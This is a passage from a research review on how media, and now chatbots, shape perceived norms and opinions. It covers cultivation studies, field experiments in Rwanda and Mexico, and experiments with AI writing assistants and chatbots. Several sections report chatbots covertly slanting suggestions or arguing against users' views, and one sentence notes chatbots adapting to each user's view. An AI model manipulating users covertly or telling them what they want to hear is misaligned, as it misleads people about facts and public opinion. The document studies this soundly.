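Gerbner and his colleagues replied in 1981 that "light" and "heavy" had always been relative terms, and that a fixed number of hours would make no sense for samples of different ages. As Potter says, this misses the point. Hirsch needed the result to hold when the boundaries changed, even if different studies used different ones. The team had a better answer about non-viewers, who were few and unusual, and so a poor guide to what ordinary viewers would be like without television. But people who watch six hours a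 day are unusual too, so the same caution should apply to them.

A three-year study of New Jersey schoolchildren offered some evidence on whether television viewing or fear came first. Gerbner and colleagues report that children who watched more television in the second year were more mistrustful and more worried about violence in the third, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier answers, IQ and social background. But children who were already fearful also went on to watch more. The researchers rightly say that both can be true, so a survey taken at a single moment probably overstates television's effect.

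### When heavy viewers become alike

The team's main response to the lack of an overall effect was that the overall result hid different effects in different groups. Their example used three statements expressing alienation, such as that the lot of the average person is getting worse. The figures below are correlations between television viewing and agreement with these statements in a 1977 national survey.

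| | Did not finish high school | High school | Some college |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Eight controls at once | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

People who had been to college were usually the least alienated, but those who watched a lot of television gave answers closer to everyone else's. Gerbner's team used the term "mainstreaming" for this pattern, in which heavy viewers from different groups become more alike. Mainstreaming could also lower a group's score. Non-white respondents were more mistrustful than white respondents on average, but among them, heavier viewing went with less mistrust. Answers about involvement in violence also fit the pattern, since higher-income heavy viewers answered much as poorer people did.

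If mainstreaming is real, a medium can narrow the range of what people assume without moving the average, as in the last row of the earlier table on how chatbots' replies might change people's guesses. But the college result comes from only about 240 people, and when an overall effect disappears, a researcher who checks enough subgroups will eventually find one where it appears by chance. Some of the convergence could also come from heavy viewers paying less attention to the questions, which would make their answers more random and shrink the differences between groups. That could explain the narrower gap in mistrust, but not the answers to the question about violence, where heavy viewers with higher incomes moved further from an even split.

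The team proposed a second process, resonance, in which television has more effect on people whose lives resemble what it shows. Among low-income city residents, who were more likely to live with crime, viewing correlated at 0.26 with an index of fear and beliefs about violence. Among high-income city residents, the correlation was 0.05. With all the controls, the correlations fell to 0.13 and zero. An earlier study in Toronto by Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald had suggested a simpler explanation, that people in dangerous neighbourhoods stay in, watch more television and are afraid for good reason.

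Hirsch objected that mainstreaming and resonance together made the theory almost impossible to refute, because researchers could call it mainstreaming if groups converged among heavy viewers and resonance if they moved apart. A researcher who applies either idea to chatbots should say beforehand which groups will converge and towards what answer.

### What a correlation of 0.1 means

Researchers have since repeated the surveys many times and combined the results using meta-analysis, which averages the findings of many studies and checks what makes them larger or smaller. In 1997, Michael Morgan, who had worked on the 1980 report, and James Shanahan pooled two decades of cultivation research and found an average correlation of about 0.09. In 2021, they and Erik Hermann published a much larger analysis of 3,842 results from 406 independent samples. The average correlation was 0.107, and it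 had stayed much the same over the decades despite cable, recording and streaming.

A correlation of 0.1 means that viewing accounts for 1% of the variation in people's answers. Suppose half of a population are heavy viewers and half of all respondents give the television answer. At that correlation, 55% of heavy viewers and 45% of light viewers will give it. Knowing a person's viewing habits would barely help predict their answer, but a 10-point gap between halves of a country would matter in an election.

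Measuring the effect on a whole society requires a different comparison, between the country as it is and the same country without television. If the correlation is entirely causal, each additional SD of viewing moves an assumption by 0.1 SD. Americans in the surveys of the late 1970s watched about three hours a day. If the SD was two hours, the average person was 1.5 SD above no viewing, and television would have moved the average answer by 0.15 SD, or 7.5 percentage points on an evenly split question. This calculation assumes that the fifth hour of television has the same effect as the first. Potter's results give reason to doubt that, because the best-fitting curve for three of his four measures was steepest at low levels of viewing, although no curve explained much of the variation.

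A meta-analysis can estimate the average correlation very precisely, but that precision doesn't show that television causes it. If most of the studies failed to account for the same other cause, such as how dangerous people's neighbourhoods were, the average has the same error. The 2021 analysis also found larger effects in smaller samples. This often happens when small studies are published only if they find an effect, so the true average may be a little lower.

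### When everyone is exposed

Gerbner argued that heavy and light viewers differed only slightly because light viewers also watched television and lived among people who watched a lot of it. His team wrote that no member of society escapes the lessons of popular entertainment. If so, comparing the two groups misses any effect television has had on both, which is called the saturation problem.

Suppose that in a country without television, 20% of people would say that strangers can't be trusted. Over thirty years, television raises this to 50% among light viewers and 55% among heavy viewers. A survey comparing the two groups would find a gap of only 5 points, although television had raised mistrust by at least 30 points in both. But the gap would be the same if rising crime had increased mistrust to 50% everywhere and television had added 5 points among heavy viewers only. It would also be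 the same if television had no effect and mistrustful people preferred to stay at home and watch it.

Saturation is therefore a good reason to expect weak survey results, but researchers could also use it to explain away weak results that have another cause. The 5-point gap alone cannot show which of the three explanations is right, however many people answer the survey. Chatbots could create the same difficulty if their influence spreads to people who never use them.

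### Soap operas in Brazil, cable in India

Researchers can avoid this problem by studying a time when television had reached some places but not others. This is a natural experiment, in which circumstances outside people's control determine who is exposed, much as a coin toss would. People choose how many hours they watch, but usually not when a transmitter goes up nearby.

In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea used the spread of the Globo network across Brazil to study television's effect on fertility. Globo's main product was the novela, an evening soap opera that much of the country watched. They examined 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999 and found that 72% of the main female characters under 50 had no children, and another 21% had only one. Brazilian women had about six children each in 1960. Nobody had designed the novelas to promote small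 families, and the characters did not argue for them.

The researchers compared how births changed in areas after Globo's television signal arrived with how they changed over the same period in areas that did not yet have it. After the signal arrived, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or 5% of the average. The effect was about as large as that of 1.6 more years of schooling, and it was larger for poorer women.

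Births did not start to fall before Globo's signal arrived, and a rival network that showed mainly imported programmes had no similar effect on births. These findings make it less likely that Globo had simply gone first to towns that were modernizing anyway. Parents' choice of names also suggests that people were paying attention to the novelas. In areas with the signal, the chance that the 20 most popular names for newborns included that of a main character from that year's novelas was about 33%, compared with 8.5% elsewhere.

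This is the best precedent so far for the kind of change in the pension example. A recurring picture of family life changed what people did, without any argument. But the researchers used census data on births, so they did not know what the women thought. Some may have come to see a small family as normal without noticing, while others may have consciously changed their minds and would have told a pollster so.

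In *The Power of TV* (2009), Robert Jensen and Emily Oster used yearly surveys of people's views in households across 180 Indian villages from 2001 to 2003. During that time, 21 of the villages got cable television. Popular cable programmes showed city families in which women had more freedom than most village women did. After cable arrived, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to want their next child to be a son. They also reported more say in household decisions, and fertility fell. Before villages got cable, attitudes there had not been changing in this direction.

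In the Indian study, stated opinions changed within about a year, so an opinion poll would have detected the change. The researchers recognize that some women may have learned from television which answers an educated interviewer would approve of, but that would not explain the fall in births. The study therefore supports the claim that television can change what people regard as normal, and is evidence against the idea that such changes usually leave opinions unchanged.

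Both studies compare places with a new medium to places without it, so they avoid the saturation problem and their results include any influence that viewers had on their neighbours. The people studied had seen few pictures of other ways of life. A chatbot user in a rich country has already seen thousands, so one more source would probably change less.

### When users order the content themselves

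Gerbner's method depends on recording what everyone watches, which was possible because a week of network drama was the same in Boston and Tucson. A chatbot produces each reply on request, so there is no schedule to record, and what recurs depends partly on what people ask. Researchers can prompt a chatbot themselves and count what it tends to include, as in the audits described earlier, but they also need to know what ordinary users receive.

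Hours of use are no longer a sensible measure of exposure either. One person may spend four hours a day correcting computer code with a chatbot, while another spends ten minutes asking it about a frail parent. Meta-analyses suggest that this problem began before chatbots. Total television viewing predicted people's answers better than viewing of a particular genre. But in *Cultivation and social media*, Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023) pooled 460 results from 66 samples and found that exposure to specific types of social media content had larger effects than general use. The overall correlation was 0.123, about the same as for television.

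Effects were also smaller in studies that measured active use of social media. Talking to a chatbot is one of the most active ways to use a medium, so chatbots may cultivate less than television does. But posting and commenting are different from asking for advice, and the studies did not randomly assign people to active or passive use.

Personalized content also complicates mainstreaming. *Cultivation Theory in the Digital Age* (2025), a review of two decades of research, argues that algorithms which choose content for each user have replaced the single mainstream with many smaller ones, so people become more like others in their own group and less like everyone else. Chatbot users' opinions could divide in this way while their shared assumptions still converged, as suggested earlier.

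Users also choose the subject, so self-selection is as much of a problem here as in agenda-setting research. If a woman's transcripts often mention care homes and she guesses that most families use them, she may have had that impression before the conversations began.

Researchers could measure exposure to chatbots more directly than they have measured exposure to television. Potter found that cultivation researchers had always relied on people's own reports of their viewing. With users' permission, researchers could count how many times a chatbot had described a family paying for care, then ask those users to estimate how many families out of 100 do so. They would also have to track which model each person used. Television violence hardly changed in 13 years, but a company can replace a chatbot's model several times in one year, so someone who uses a chatbot for two years may not receive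 the same message throughout.

Shrum's explanation supports two conflicting predictions about chatbots. Viewers who remember that a murder happened in a drama can set it aside, but a chatbot's advice is not presented as fiction, so users would have less reason to discount it. However, a sentence about what "many families" do is much less vivid than a character someone has followed for years, and may not come to mind. Researchers could repeat the 1998 experiment by reminding some users of their chatbot conversations before asking for estimates. If the reminder changed only heavy users' estimates, those users had probably been drawing on the chatbot without realizing it.

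Research connecting cultivation to AI has so far mostly addressed other questions. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (2026) examines how exposure to news and entertainment about AI is associated with people's estimates of its development. AI is the subject of those messages, but older media still deliver them. *Cultivation Theory in the Digital Age* leaves the effects of AI-generated content to future research. No study appears to have compared heavy and light chatbot users on questions with a "chatbot answer" yet. A study that did so with a single survey would face Hirsch's objections.

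## Can media change perceived norms and leave personal beliefs alone?

Cultivation research left open whether a medium can change assumptions without changing opinions. A few later researchers asked the same people both what they believed and what they thought was the norm around them. Their studies are the closest precedent for silent drift because they could detect a change in perceived norms even when personal beliefs stayed the same.

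### A year of radio drama in Rwanda

In the early 1990s, a Rwandan radio station encouraged violence against the Tutsi minority, about three-quarters of whom died in the genocide of 1994. Ten years later, the Dutch organization La Benevolencija began broadcasting *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a soap opera meant to promote reconciliation. In the story, two communities fall out over land and government favours, and one attacks the other. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace, in defiance of their leaders.

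The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested the programme in 12 communities. Eight represented the general population, two consisted of genocide survivors and two of Twa, a small minority. She paired each community with the most similar one of the same kind and randomly chose one from each pair to hear *Musekeweya*. The other six heard *Urunana*, a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. Both groups got a drama, a monthly gathering and free drinks, so only the drama's content differed.

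Paluck randomly selected 40 adults in each community, 480 in all. Every month for a year, Rwandan assistants played them four 20-minute episodes on a portable stereo. People listened in groups, as most Rwandans without a radio do. *Musekeweya* was also on national radio, so Paluck asked the health groups not to listen to it and promised them recordings at the end of the study. If some of them listened anyway, her results would understate the effect.

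At the end of the year, interviewers read out statements, and participants pointed to one of four circles of increasing size to show how much they agreed. Paluck classed some statements as personal beliefs and others as norms. The last column below shows how much closer the reconciliation listeners were to the programme's message than the health listeners, in standard deviations of an underlying scale of agreement.

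| Statement (shortened) | Classed as | Shift towards the message |
|---|---|---|
| Mass violence grows out of small acts | Belief | 0.04 |
| Mass violence comes suddenly (the programme disputes this) | Belief | 0.00 |
| Bystanders to evil share responsibility | Belief | −0.01 |
| Marriage between groups contributes to peace | Belief | −0.12 |
| Traumatized people are "crazy" (disputed) | Belief | 0.00 |
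| Perpetrators can be traumatized too | Belief | 0.08 |
| People can recover from trauma | Belief | −0.15 |
| I advise my children to marry within our group (disputed) | Norm | 0.28 |
| It is naive to trust (disputed) | Norm | 0.14 |
| There is mistrust in my community | Norm | 0.10 |
| We should keep quiet when we disagree (disputed) | Norm | 0.29 |
| I should never talk about painful experiences (disputed) | Norm | 0.22 |

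Four of the five norm shifts were statistically significant, all except the one about mistrust in the community. For example, someone with a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within the group would have had a roughly 40% chance after a year of *Musekeweya*. The only significant shift in belief was in the opposite direction to the one intended, with reconciliation listeners less confident that people can recover from trauma.

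Paluck also observed behaviour. At a farewell party, her team gave each community a stereo and a set of cassettes and suggested that people decide together how to share them. Two researchers took notes from the back. In the health groups, somebody usually proposed giving the stereo to the local authority, and everyone agreed. In the reconciliation groups, others often objected to this proposal, saying that the group could look after the stereo or elect someone to do so. The researchers counted seven dissenting opinions and seven remarks about the group's ability to cooperate across the six reconciliation groups, compared with one of each across the six health groups.

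When the two counts are added together, the reconciliation group scored higher in every pair. If the programme had no effect, that would happen by luck about once in 64 times, which is the strongest evidence six pairs can provide. The interviews involved far more people, but people in one community may influence each other. Paluck allowed for this and found that neighbours' answers were hardly more alike than strangers'. But such corrections are less reliable with only 12 communities, and one outspoken elder could have affected a whole group.

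J-PAL's *Using Media to Change Norms and Behaviors in Post-Genocide Rwanda* summarizes a companion analysis of 14 sites, including prisons, where groups acted out how they would care for hungry refugees. Of the health groups' 21 ideas, 16 involved asking the government or an aid organization for help, while the reconciliation groups agreed to share what little they had. This supports the result about deference but does not replicate it, because the evidence comes from the same year of radio listening.

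### Were the norm questions easier to move?

Paluck concluded that the drama changed perceived norms but not beliefs. But the belief and norm statements differ in subject as well as in whose views they concern. Most of the belief statements are about the causes of violence and the nature of trauma, which these participants knew from terrible first-hand experience. The programme taught that violence builds up gradually, but one participant disagreed, recalling that "it fell upon us like a sudden rain". Most of the norm statements are about how to behave, which is what a soap opera shows best.

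Some beliefs also had little room to rise. Average agreement that violence grows out of small acts was already 3.6 on the four-point scale. That can't be the whole explanation, because average agreement that violence comes suddenly was about 2.8 in both groups, which left plenty of room to move in either direction.

A more serious problem is that most of the norm statements are about the respondent's own opinions, such as whether it is naive to trust or whether people should keep quiet when they disagree. Only the statement about mistrust in the community clearly describes what other people are like, and it was the one that showed no significant change. A Rwandan pollster who had asked whether people should speak up would have found a shift in stated opinion. The interviews may therefore show that the drama changed opinions about conduct but not beliefs about causes, which is a much weaker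 precedent for norms changing while stated opinions stay the same.

The group discussions provide better evidence about perceived norms. When people explained how marriage between groups could bring peace, 27% of comments in the reconciliation groups said it sets an example or changes what others accept, compared with 6% in the health groups. No comments in the reconciliation groups described such a marriage as a private choice, compared with 11% in the health groups. Participants agreed in private that there was mistrust in their community, but in front of their neighbours, 39% of comments in the health groups flatly denied it, compared with 7% in the reconciliation groups. This suggests a change in what people felt they could say aloud.

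The reconciliation listeners were also probably not just trying to please the researchers. If they had been, they would probably have repeated the programme's lessons about violence and trauma too, since its characters explained these at length. Similarly, the health programme's listeners agreed slightly more often than the other group that every pregnant woman should have an AIDS test, but their beliefs about AIDS were no more accurate.

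### Two Supreme Court rulings

Researchers can avoid mismatched questions by asking respondents what they think about an issue and what they believe other people think about it. Margaret Tankard and Paluck (2017) did this in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, around the time of the June 2015 ruling that gave same-sex couples throughout the United States the right to marry.

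Researchers questioned 1,063 people five times between March and late July, before and after the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage. Immediately after the ruling, people thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage than they had thought before, but their own attitudes did not change, so a poll of personal views would have missed the shift. A separate data set comparing different people before and after the ruling showed the same pattern. According to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017), the rise in perceived support was still there weeks later and did not depend on people's politics.

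This is close to the pattern that silent drift requires, but it was sudden and concerned an issue that Americans had argued about for years. The study also had no comparison group, because researchers could not keep some Americans from hearing about the ruling. Tankard and Paluck had addressed this with an experiment before the ruling, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*. Some participants read a made-up expert opinion that a favourable ruling was very likely, and others read that it was very unlikely. Those who expected a favourable ruling thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but they were also more supportive themselves. The experiment therefore shifted both perceived norms and personal attitudes, and only the surveys, which lacked random assignment, found a change in norms without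 a change in attitudes.

Attitudes may also follow norms later. Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert interviewed the same Iowa residents before and after the state's Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage and found that some changed their own views. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a longer study in which bias fell more sharply in states that had passed their own laws. Those states may differ in other ways, but if attitudes do follow norms, opinion polls may stay flat only temporarily after norms change.

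A later ruling helps to explain why perceived norms moved. In 2022, the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, against the view of most Americans. *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* (Clark, Paluck and colleagues, 2023) found that, among people questioned repeatedly, the perceived share of Americans who favoured legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points after the ruling. If people had inferred public opinion from the ruling, their estimates should have fallen.

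Clark and colleagues think people were responding to the reaction they could see, including protests, television coverage and widely shared polls showing that most Americans opposed the ruling. The same may have happened in 2015. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, the researchers recall that weddings filled social media and the White House was lit in rainbow colours. They had therefore measured the effect of the 2015 ruling together with any effect of the public response to it.

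Norms and opinions were harder to separate in 2022. Among people who were surveyed repeatedly, personal support for legal abortion did not change significantly. But in a larger set of surveys, with mostly different people each time, personal support rose by 2.6 points and perceived support by 2.0, so opinions moved at least as much as norms did.

### Hearing it alone or with the neighbours

Rwandans listened to *Musekeweya* together, and Americans could watch each other react to the rulings, so people in both groups could see that others had heard the same thing. That shared exposure may matter because many norms depend on common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

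Suppose ten neighbours all disapprove of a man who beats his wife, but each believes only three of the others do. Each would confront him only if they expected at least five others to back them up, so nobody does. A leaflet through every door might strengthen each neighbour's disapproval, but it would not change the number of allies each expects. If all ten heard the same message at a public meeting, each would see the others hearing it. They might then raise their guesses to five or more and act, even if the message had not changed anyone's own view.

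In *The Diffusion of International Norms*, Eric Arias (2015) tried to separate these two routes in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican town of about 2,500 people. Working with UNESCO, he used an hour-long audio soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. The script included lines such as "the citizens of Quialana believe that beating women is wrong".

The town had a loudspeaker on the roof of the town hall, but steep slopes kept the sound from reaching some households. Arias randomly invited some of the households within its reach to listen together in a cafeteria, while the others could hear the broadcast from home. Among the households beyond its reach, he randomly chose some to receive the soap opera on a CD, and the rest received nothing. The people who delivered the CDs kept the other copies out of sight and presented the offer as exclusive, so that listeners would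 not think their neighbours had one too.

A few days later, interviewers questioned 340 people. The table compares each group with the 103 people who received nothing.

| How people could hear it | People | Say violence against women happens in the town | Think the community sees it as a serious problem | Signed a petition for a support group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to the cafeteria | 96 | +0.29 SD | +0.64 SD | +18 points |
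| Loudspeaker only | 82 | +0.45 SD | +0.40 SD | +6 points |
| Private CD | 59 | −0.08 SD | −0.13 SD | +2 points |

The private CD had no detectable effect on any measure. Public exposure changed both the perceived norm and the answers that Arias treats as personal beliefs. People invited to the cafeteria were 14 points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if they heard a neighbour beating his wife. But they were more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. Arias suggests that they may have learned how common the violence was, or expected men to react badly to growing opposition.

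Quialana therefore doesn't show norms changing while personal attitudes stayed the same. It matters because it compares public and private listening, but that comparison is weaker than it looks. Arias randomized who got a CD and who got an invitation, but whether people could hear the loudspeaker depended on the hills. The two parts of town were similar on 20 characteristics, such as schooling and car ownership, but their attitudes to violence could have differed from the start. The comparison between households invited to the cafeteria and those that had only the loudspeaker was randomized, but it showed no clear difference on most measures, and only about a quarter of the invited households came.

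The estimates are also imprecise because the CD group had only 59 people. The effect of private listening on the perceived norm could plausibly have been anything from about −0.5 to +0.3 SD. That range rules out an effect as large as the cafeteria group's, but not a small one, and the estimate is based on one hour of listening. In *How Media Influence Social Norms*, a policy brief on the experiment, Kumar advises campaigners to give public delivery more weight than private. That is sensible advice for a similar campaign, but results from one town can't show that private messages never change norms.

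### Why private conversation is a problem

A chatbot conversation is much more like the CD than the loudspeaker, because the daughter who asks about her father reads the reply alone and her neighbours don't know what it contained. Suppose chatbots led everyone in her town to think it acceptable to pay for a parent's care. Each person might still believe that the neighbours expected a daughter to take her father in, and might hide the brochures when they visited.

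In the reverse of silent drift, private opinions would change while the perceived norm stayed the same. Opinion polls would show the change, because people can tell pollsters privately what they think. Psychologists call the result pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it. If common knowledge is necessary for norms to change, widespread use of chatbots could produce more pluralistic ignorance.

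The objection applies to some things a society takes for granted more than others. The neighbours in the example need common knowledge because each is afraid to act alone. The daughter needs nobody's cooperation to think of a care home first, to start saying "respite care", or to guess that half of all families pay for help, so defaults, vocabulary and prevalence estimates could all change in private. The objection is strongest for norms that people follow because they expect approval or blame from others, and those norms often matter most when someone has to decide in public.

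### Can a private medium have public effects?

Some chatbot output reaches people outside the conversation. People use chatbots to write posts, articles and messages, which others then read as the sender's own views, as the daughter's brother did with her draft. If many people published text with similar assumptions, readers could come to think that everyone accepts those assumptions, without knowing that software had helped write the text. Clark and colleagues explain the abortion results by the same kind of inference, in which people judge what the public thinks from the posts and coverage they see.

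For this to happen, the drafts would have to change which views or assumptions people express, not only their grammar. Text on the internet is also not always common knowledge. A reader can see that a post has thousands of likes, but a personalized feed gives little idea of what the neighbours have seen.

The other possibility is that users treat the chatbot itself as a summary of what people think. The Association for Psychological Science lists three sources people infer norms from: the behaviour of people they know, summary information about a group (such as a poll), and signals from institutions. When a chatbot writes that "most families find this hard", it is giving summary information about a group. Nobody was surveyed, but a user who knows that the chatbot learned from a vast body of text might still give the claim some of the authority of a survey.

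The evidence is mixed. The soap opera in Quialana included statements about what the townspeople believed, but people who heard it on a private CD did not change their view of the town. In Tankard and Paluck's experiment before the 2015 ruling, participants read a short text about a likely court decision, without gathering to see each other's reactions, and their estimates of public support changed. People can evidently learn about a norm by reading, even though reading alone cannot tell them what others have learned.

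One explanation for the difference is that people in Quialana already knew their neighbours, so a soap opera could add little to what they knew. No American can observe what the whole country thinks about marriage, so even a forecast of a court ruling is some evidence of it. If this is right, chatbots would influence what users think strangers accept more than what they think their neighbours accept. The daughter might come to believe that families across the country now pay for care, but she might still expect the woman next door to disapprove.

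People who treat chatbots as a summary of public opinion may get different pictures of it. Chatbots often adapt to the user, so two people with opposite views may each conclude that most others agree with them. Models also understate how much everyday norms differ between societies, so a user who relied on a chatbot for local norms could learn the wrong ones.

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether people use chatbots in this way. Researchers could give all participants the same chatbot advice and randomly vary what each group is told about it. One group would hear nothing more, another would hear that the advice reflects what people in their country commonly write, and a third would hear, truthfully, that everyone in their town is receiving the same advice. Participants would then report what they think about paying for care, what they think most people in the country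 accept, and what they think their neighbours accept. If only the third group changed its answer about the neighbours, the privacy of chatbot conversations would be a barrier to changing local norms. If the first group changed its answers about other people as much as the third did, that privacy would matter much less.

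## What have experiments with chatbots and AI text found?

In most experiments with chatbots, researchers randomly decide who talks to a chatbot or reads its text, then ask everyone for their own opinion, usually about a policy, rather than what they think their neighbours accept. The results are good evidence on whether stated opinions change, but poor evidence on whether people's beliefs about their neighbours change. Silent drift would require the second to change without the first. The results also depend heavily on how openly the AI tried to persuade. The daughter's chatbot was not trying to persuade her, so the experiments closest to her case are those in which the AI only gave information or advice.

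### Summaries and advice without a persuasive purpose

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read short summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some people read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read factually accurate ones by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher. Participants then gave opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

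The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o, a difference of 0.14 SD. Shu and colleagues describe this as a move from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, but the averages differ by only a tenth of a point and happen to fall on either side of 3.5. Their deliberately slanted summaries are a better basis for judging the size of the effect. Those with a liberal framing raised the average to 3.67, so GPT-4o's default summaries had about half the effect of intentionally liberal ones.

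Even this small effect is uncertain. The ordinary GPT-4o summaries had no statistically significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analysed separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis moderately favoured no effect in each of the three. If the summaries had no effect in any group, the overall average could rise only if the mix of groups differed. So either the subgroup analysis missed a small effect, or slightly more liberals happened to receive the AI text.

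The outcome was also a stated opinion about whether strikes are appropriate. A summary that dwells on the strikers' grievances might change what readers picture when someone mentions a strike, or how many Americans they think approve of one, but asking for their own opinion would not reveal either change.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar comparison for conversations. Some people had an informational chat with a model, some talked to a model instructed to argue for a side, and others had no conversation. Talking to the model that argued for a side had a large effect on political opinions. The informational chat had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had said beforehand would interest them.

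In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) measured spending as well as beliefs. They surveyed about 4,000 Americans on inflation in July 2026, randomly assigning them to see the past inflation rate, talk to an AI assistant for up to five minutes, do both or do neither. Most people who talked to the assistant asked about their household budgets, and it generally advised them to cut back. This advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their narratives about inflation and their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged.

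A person's explanation of why prices rise is much closer to a background assumption than their opinion on interest rates is. On this evidence, a chatbot can change what people do without changing how they think the world works. The daughter might likewise hire a carer on a chatbot's advice and still think of paid care as unusual. But five minutes is very little time, and an assistant has no particular reason to explain inflation to people who ask how to save on groceries. If assumptions change because people see others acting differently, as the theory of norms as learned predictions suggests, people's explanations of inflation would change later than their spending.

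### Suggestions that finish the sentence

Writing assistants suggest words while people are still deciding what to say. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key. The researchers did not tell the model to favour any culture, but its first suggestion to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

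The suggestions made Indian and American essays more alike. On a similarity scale from −1 to 1, the average pair scored 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A program trained to tell the two nationalities apart was right 90.6% of the time for unaided essays and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the leave request alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. That task did not ask for a dish or a festival, so the change was probably in style. The suggestions moved Indians' writing towards unaided American writing more than they moved Americans' writing towards Indian writing.

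Some of these differences are less certain than they appear from the published statistics, because the researchers treated thousands of essay pairs as independent when comparing similarity, although each essay appeared in two dozen or more pairs.

Agarwal and colleagues also recorded which examples people chose, which is as close as any of these experiments comes to measuring defaults. None of the 24 Indians who wrote unaided named sushi as their favourite food, but three of the 36 who had suggestions did. Indian public figures appeared in 54% of unaided essays and 44% of assisted ones, while Christmas appeared in 12.5% of unaided essays and 13.9% of assisted ones. The numbers are so small that, even if the suggestions had no effect, all three sushi essays would come from the assisted group about one time in five.

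People also chose their examples while the suggestions were on the screen, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. Someone who wrote "sushi" may have accepted the suggestion only to save typing. To find out whether people's default examples had changed, the researchers would have had to ask them again later, without the assistant.

The details that the assisted essays left out may matter more than the sushi. One unaided writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family at Diwali. Essays written with suggestions tended to describe lights, sweets and family gatherings, which are accurate details but could apply to many festivals. A reader who knew Diwali only from the assisted essays would know less about it.

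### A hidden slant

Other researchers have deliberately given writing assistants a slant. According to the literature review in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), Arnold, Bhat and their colleagues found that people wrote more positive reviews when the assistant leaned positive and more negative ones when it leaned negative. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) then tested whether the writers' own opinions changed too.

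Researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, now a very old model, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Each slant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence in a post would argue for the model's side. People who had the assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without it on average, and most did not accept whatever it offered.

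Later in the same session, the researchers asked whether social media is good for society. In the unaided group, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had praised it. The favourable slant shifted opinion by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those whose probable view the assistant contradicted, only 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

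Judges found that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, a much stronger slant than an ordinary assistant would show on most subjects. The researchers also asked about people's earlier opinions only at the end, after the assistant had affected how people remembered them. But the two slants moved opinions in opposite directions, so merely using an assistant can't explain the result.

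Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this to other issues in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. In a survey after the writing task, participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Sterling Williams-Ceci says in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that one reason for the research was how common such suggestions have become in Gmail, Google Docs and social media.

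Participants in the writing experiments did not realize that the assistant favored one side, but their answers to a direct question changed, so a pollster would have caught the influence. Silent drift would require a change that direct questions about the issue do not pick up. Hidden influence is therefore not enough to make silent drift plausible. If anything, the writing experiments are evidence that a hidden slant on a disputed issue will show up in polls.

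These experiments are more useful as evidence of spillover, since they show that an assistant can change the views people express to readers. Jakesch and colleagues had 500 judges label what each sentence argued. To test perceived norms with the same material, they could have had other readers read a stack of assisted or unaided posts and then guess how many Americans think social media is good for society.

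### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these experiments were short, but drift would be slow. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a longer exposure in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

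Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, after one open conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot could gradually change political opinions without users noticing. People chose their own subjects, as they do in ordinary life, and any slant had two months to accumulate. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about ±0.09 SD, and adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow it. The true effect of covert argument could therefore be zero or several times the estimate, but it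 is unlikely to be as large as the effect of the open conversation.

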